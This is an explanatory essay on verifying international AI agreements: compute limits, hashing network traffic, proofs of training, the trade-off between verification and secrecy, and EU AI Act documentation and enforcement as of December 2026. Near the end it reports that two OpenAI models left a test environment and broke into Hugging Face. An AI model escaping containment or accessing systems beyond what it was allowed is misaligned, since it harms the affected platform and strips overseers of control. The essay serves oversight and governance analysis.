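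A training run can span several data centres. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 and Google trained Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters. For such runs, the Verifier must combine observations from every site, although the clocks differ and different companies or states may control the connections.

Spreading out a run also makes it easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a state could secretly carry out a large run by combining many data centres with around 5,000 chips each. A treaty that exempted data centres of this size would leave a serious gap. Shavit describes a similar problem, in which companies each contribute a few chips to a run, and suggests sampling from all of their chips together.

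### Is a limit on compute enough?

Researchers disagree about which properties a Verifier should aim to prove. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues see compute limits as the most immediate use of their proofs. Regulators already use such limits but rely on developers' own figures, so a proof of compute would be useful without any new law. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues start with pretraining because every later version of a model depends on it. Their running counter could also reveal a violation before the model was finished.

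They add that the technology has to exist before treaty negotiations start. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 and still has no system for checking compliance.

*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. Four would forbid training above a compute ceiling, which ranges from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The other four focus on verification and leave the number unspecified. The thousandfold range suggests that supporters of a ceiling are far from agreeing on which models to forbid.

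Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks such totals say too little to prevent covert AI development. The paper considers rules that the United States and China might agree on:

- Developers report their models during and after training, along with the software that lets the models use tools.
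- Nobody uses a model, even inside the company, until it is on an approved list.
- Nobody uses AI for certain purposes, such as covert influence campaigns.

A Verifier could know the exact FLOP count of every training run and still not know whether anyone had broken these rules. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that can identify every computation a model performs. Devices on the network cables would hash all the traffic, and the Prover would store the data. The Verifier could later demand random samples of it for analysis in a sealed environment that outputs only what both sides have agreed to disclose.

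This is a much bigger project than counting FLOP, and Cankaya asks readers whether it attempts too much. Guards or cameras would have to protect the equipment all the time. With so many checks, harmless faults would also produce mismatches, and the two sides would need a procedure to tell these apart from cheating. To limit the cost, Cankaya proposes using existing equipment and keeping the price below 10% of the monitored hardware's, ideally below 1%.

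The disagreement is partly about what the rules are for. The EU uses compute to decide which developers have extra duties, and for that purpose an accurate compute total is nearly all the Verifier needs. Cankaya's objection seems right for a treaty meant to stop a rival from secretly building or using a dangerous model, because a state could train a forbidden kind of model while staying below the compute limit.

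### Identifying the models, data and code

Baker and colleagues would rather have the Verifier establish which models, data and code the Prover used than choose one property to test in advance. The Verifier could then run any test a rule requires, including tests nobody had thought of when the parties signed the agreement.

This flexibility is useful because a rule about FLOP may turn out to miss the danger. But someone still has to decide which tests to run, and Baker and colleagues acknowledge that current tests of AI risks are limited. Their approach also covers only large-scale use of compute. For example, they think a Verifier could check a rule about 90% of a leading model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because a Prover could break the stricter rule with very little compute.

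They don't expect any limit to hold forever, either. As chips and algorithms improve, more people will be able to train a model with a given ability. Verification would mainly give governments time to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

### Does more assurance expose more secrets?

In *Proving the Negative*, an essay in the defence publication War on the Rocks, Daley (2026) argues that better verification can make an agreement harder to reach. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspectors could have determined whether a tremor was an earthquake or a bomb, but they could also have used their visits to spy. The treaty the two sides signed later that year did not cover underground tests, the ones that needed inspections.

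AI data centres have the same problem, because one cluster may serve customers, researchers and the military. A monitor confirming that a run stayed below a limit might also learn how many chips a state has, how they are connected and how quickly it could put them to other uses. Over time, even brief reports might show how often a company runs experiments, and a rival could combine this with satellite images and job advertisements. The rival could also store the reports and analyse them again when better AI is available.

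Daley expects a vicious circle. Fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, which leaves doubts about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement use those doubts to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

One reply is that a trusted cluster would let the Verifier examine a lot while learning little. The information leaked depends mostly on what leaves the cluster, so Baker's broad approach doesn't have to expose more than checking a simple compute limit would.

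Baker and colleagues also think a list of data centres is much less sensitive than the models inside them. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an enemy choose targets.

These replies weaken Daley's argument but don't remove the problem. Daley agrees that a well-designed zero-knowledge proof can limit what the proof itself reveals. Such a proof can't limit what a rival works out from other sources, or settle how much remaining doubt a government should accept. Daley suggests measuring how much each method leaks, including after repeated use, and having both sides test the methods together before they fix their negotiating positions.

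Daley still thinks it is sensible to monitor training compute for now, because a large run needs chips and power that are hard to hide. But the Verifier would have to discover a forbidden run before someone copied the model for the discovery to serve as a warning. Shavit's inspectors would aim to find a run within 30 days of its end, and someone could copy the model in that time. They could search for smaller runs to catch a large one before it finished, but this would take more inspections.

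Opinions also differ on how soon this could work. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, concludes that states could verify compliance with AI rules in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would need to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides trust. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* is more cautious about the individual parts. It classes proofs of training and tamper-proof monitoring processors as still needing research and development.

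### What the EU already makes developers document

The EU's AI Act requires every developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, with some exceptions for open-source models, and to hand it over when the authorities ask. Erben and colleagues explain that it must include the computing resources, the training time, the energy used, and the design of the model and its training process. Annex XI of the Act also lists the number of parameters and the type and origin of the training data. So the documents already cover most of the properties that a proof of training could show:

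| Property | What the developer must document | What a proof could add |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and weights | The architecture, the number of parameters and the main design choices | Evidence that this architecture and training code produced these weights |
| Loss | Not listed by name | The loss on text that the Verifier chose |
| Compute | Resources used, such as the number of FLOP, and energy | A count based on the steps the developer really ran |
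| Time | Training time | An upper limit, if the developer made commitments before and after the run |
| Data | Type, origin and methods of selection | Evidence that the model trained on a particular dataset, and samples of its content |

The main difference is that the documents are the developer's own account. Erben and colleagues suggest checking them against each other. For example, the regulator could use the energy figure to estimate how long the chips ran, and compare the result with the declared FLOP. This would catch careless mistakes and clumsy lies, but not a developer that made all its figures agree. Even honest estimates can differ by a factor of two.

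The regulator could also ask cloud companies for their records, but about 75% of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest finding developers that declare nothing by keeping a map of large clusters, requiring cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, and protecting whistleblowers.

### Enforcement in December 2026

The European Commission's AI Office has enforced these duties since August. It can evaluate models, impose fines, demand documents under Article 91 and order changes under Article 93, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The office has also opened a channel for whistleblowers and two for complaints.

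The AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that in September, after incidents involving OpenAI's AI agents, a Commission spokesman said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

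In one of these incidents, two of OpenAI's models left a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Even a perfect record of how OpenAI trained the models wouldn't have included the break-in, because it happened after that training.

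The Commission now has considerable powers but little capacity to use them. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff in July, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.
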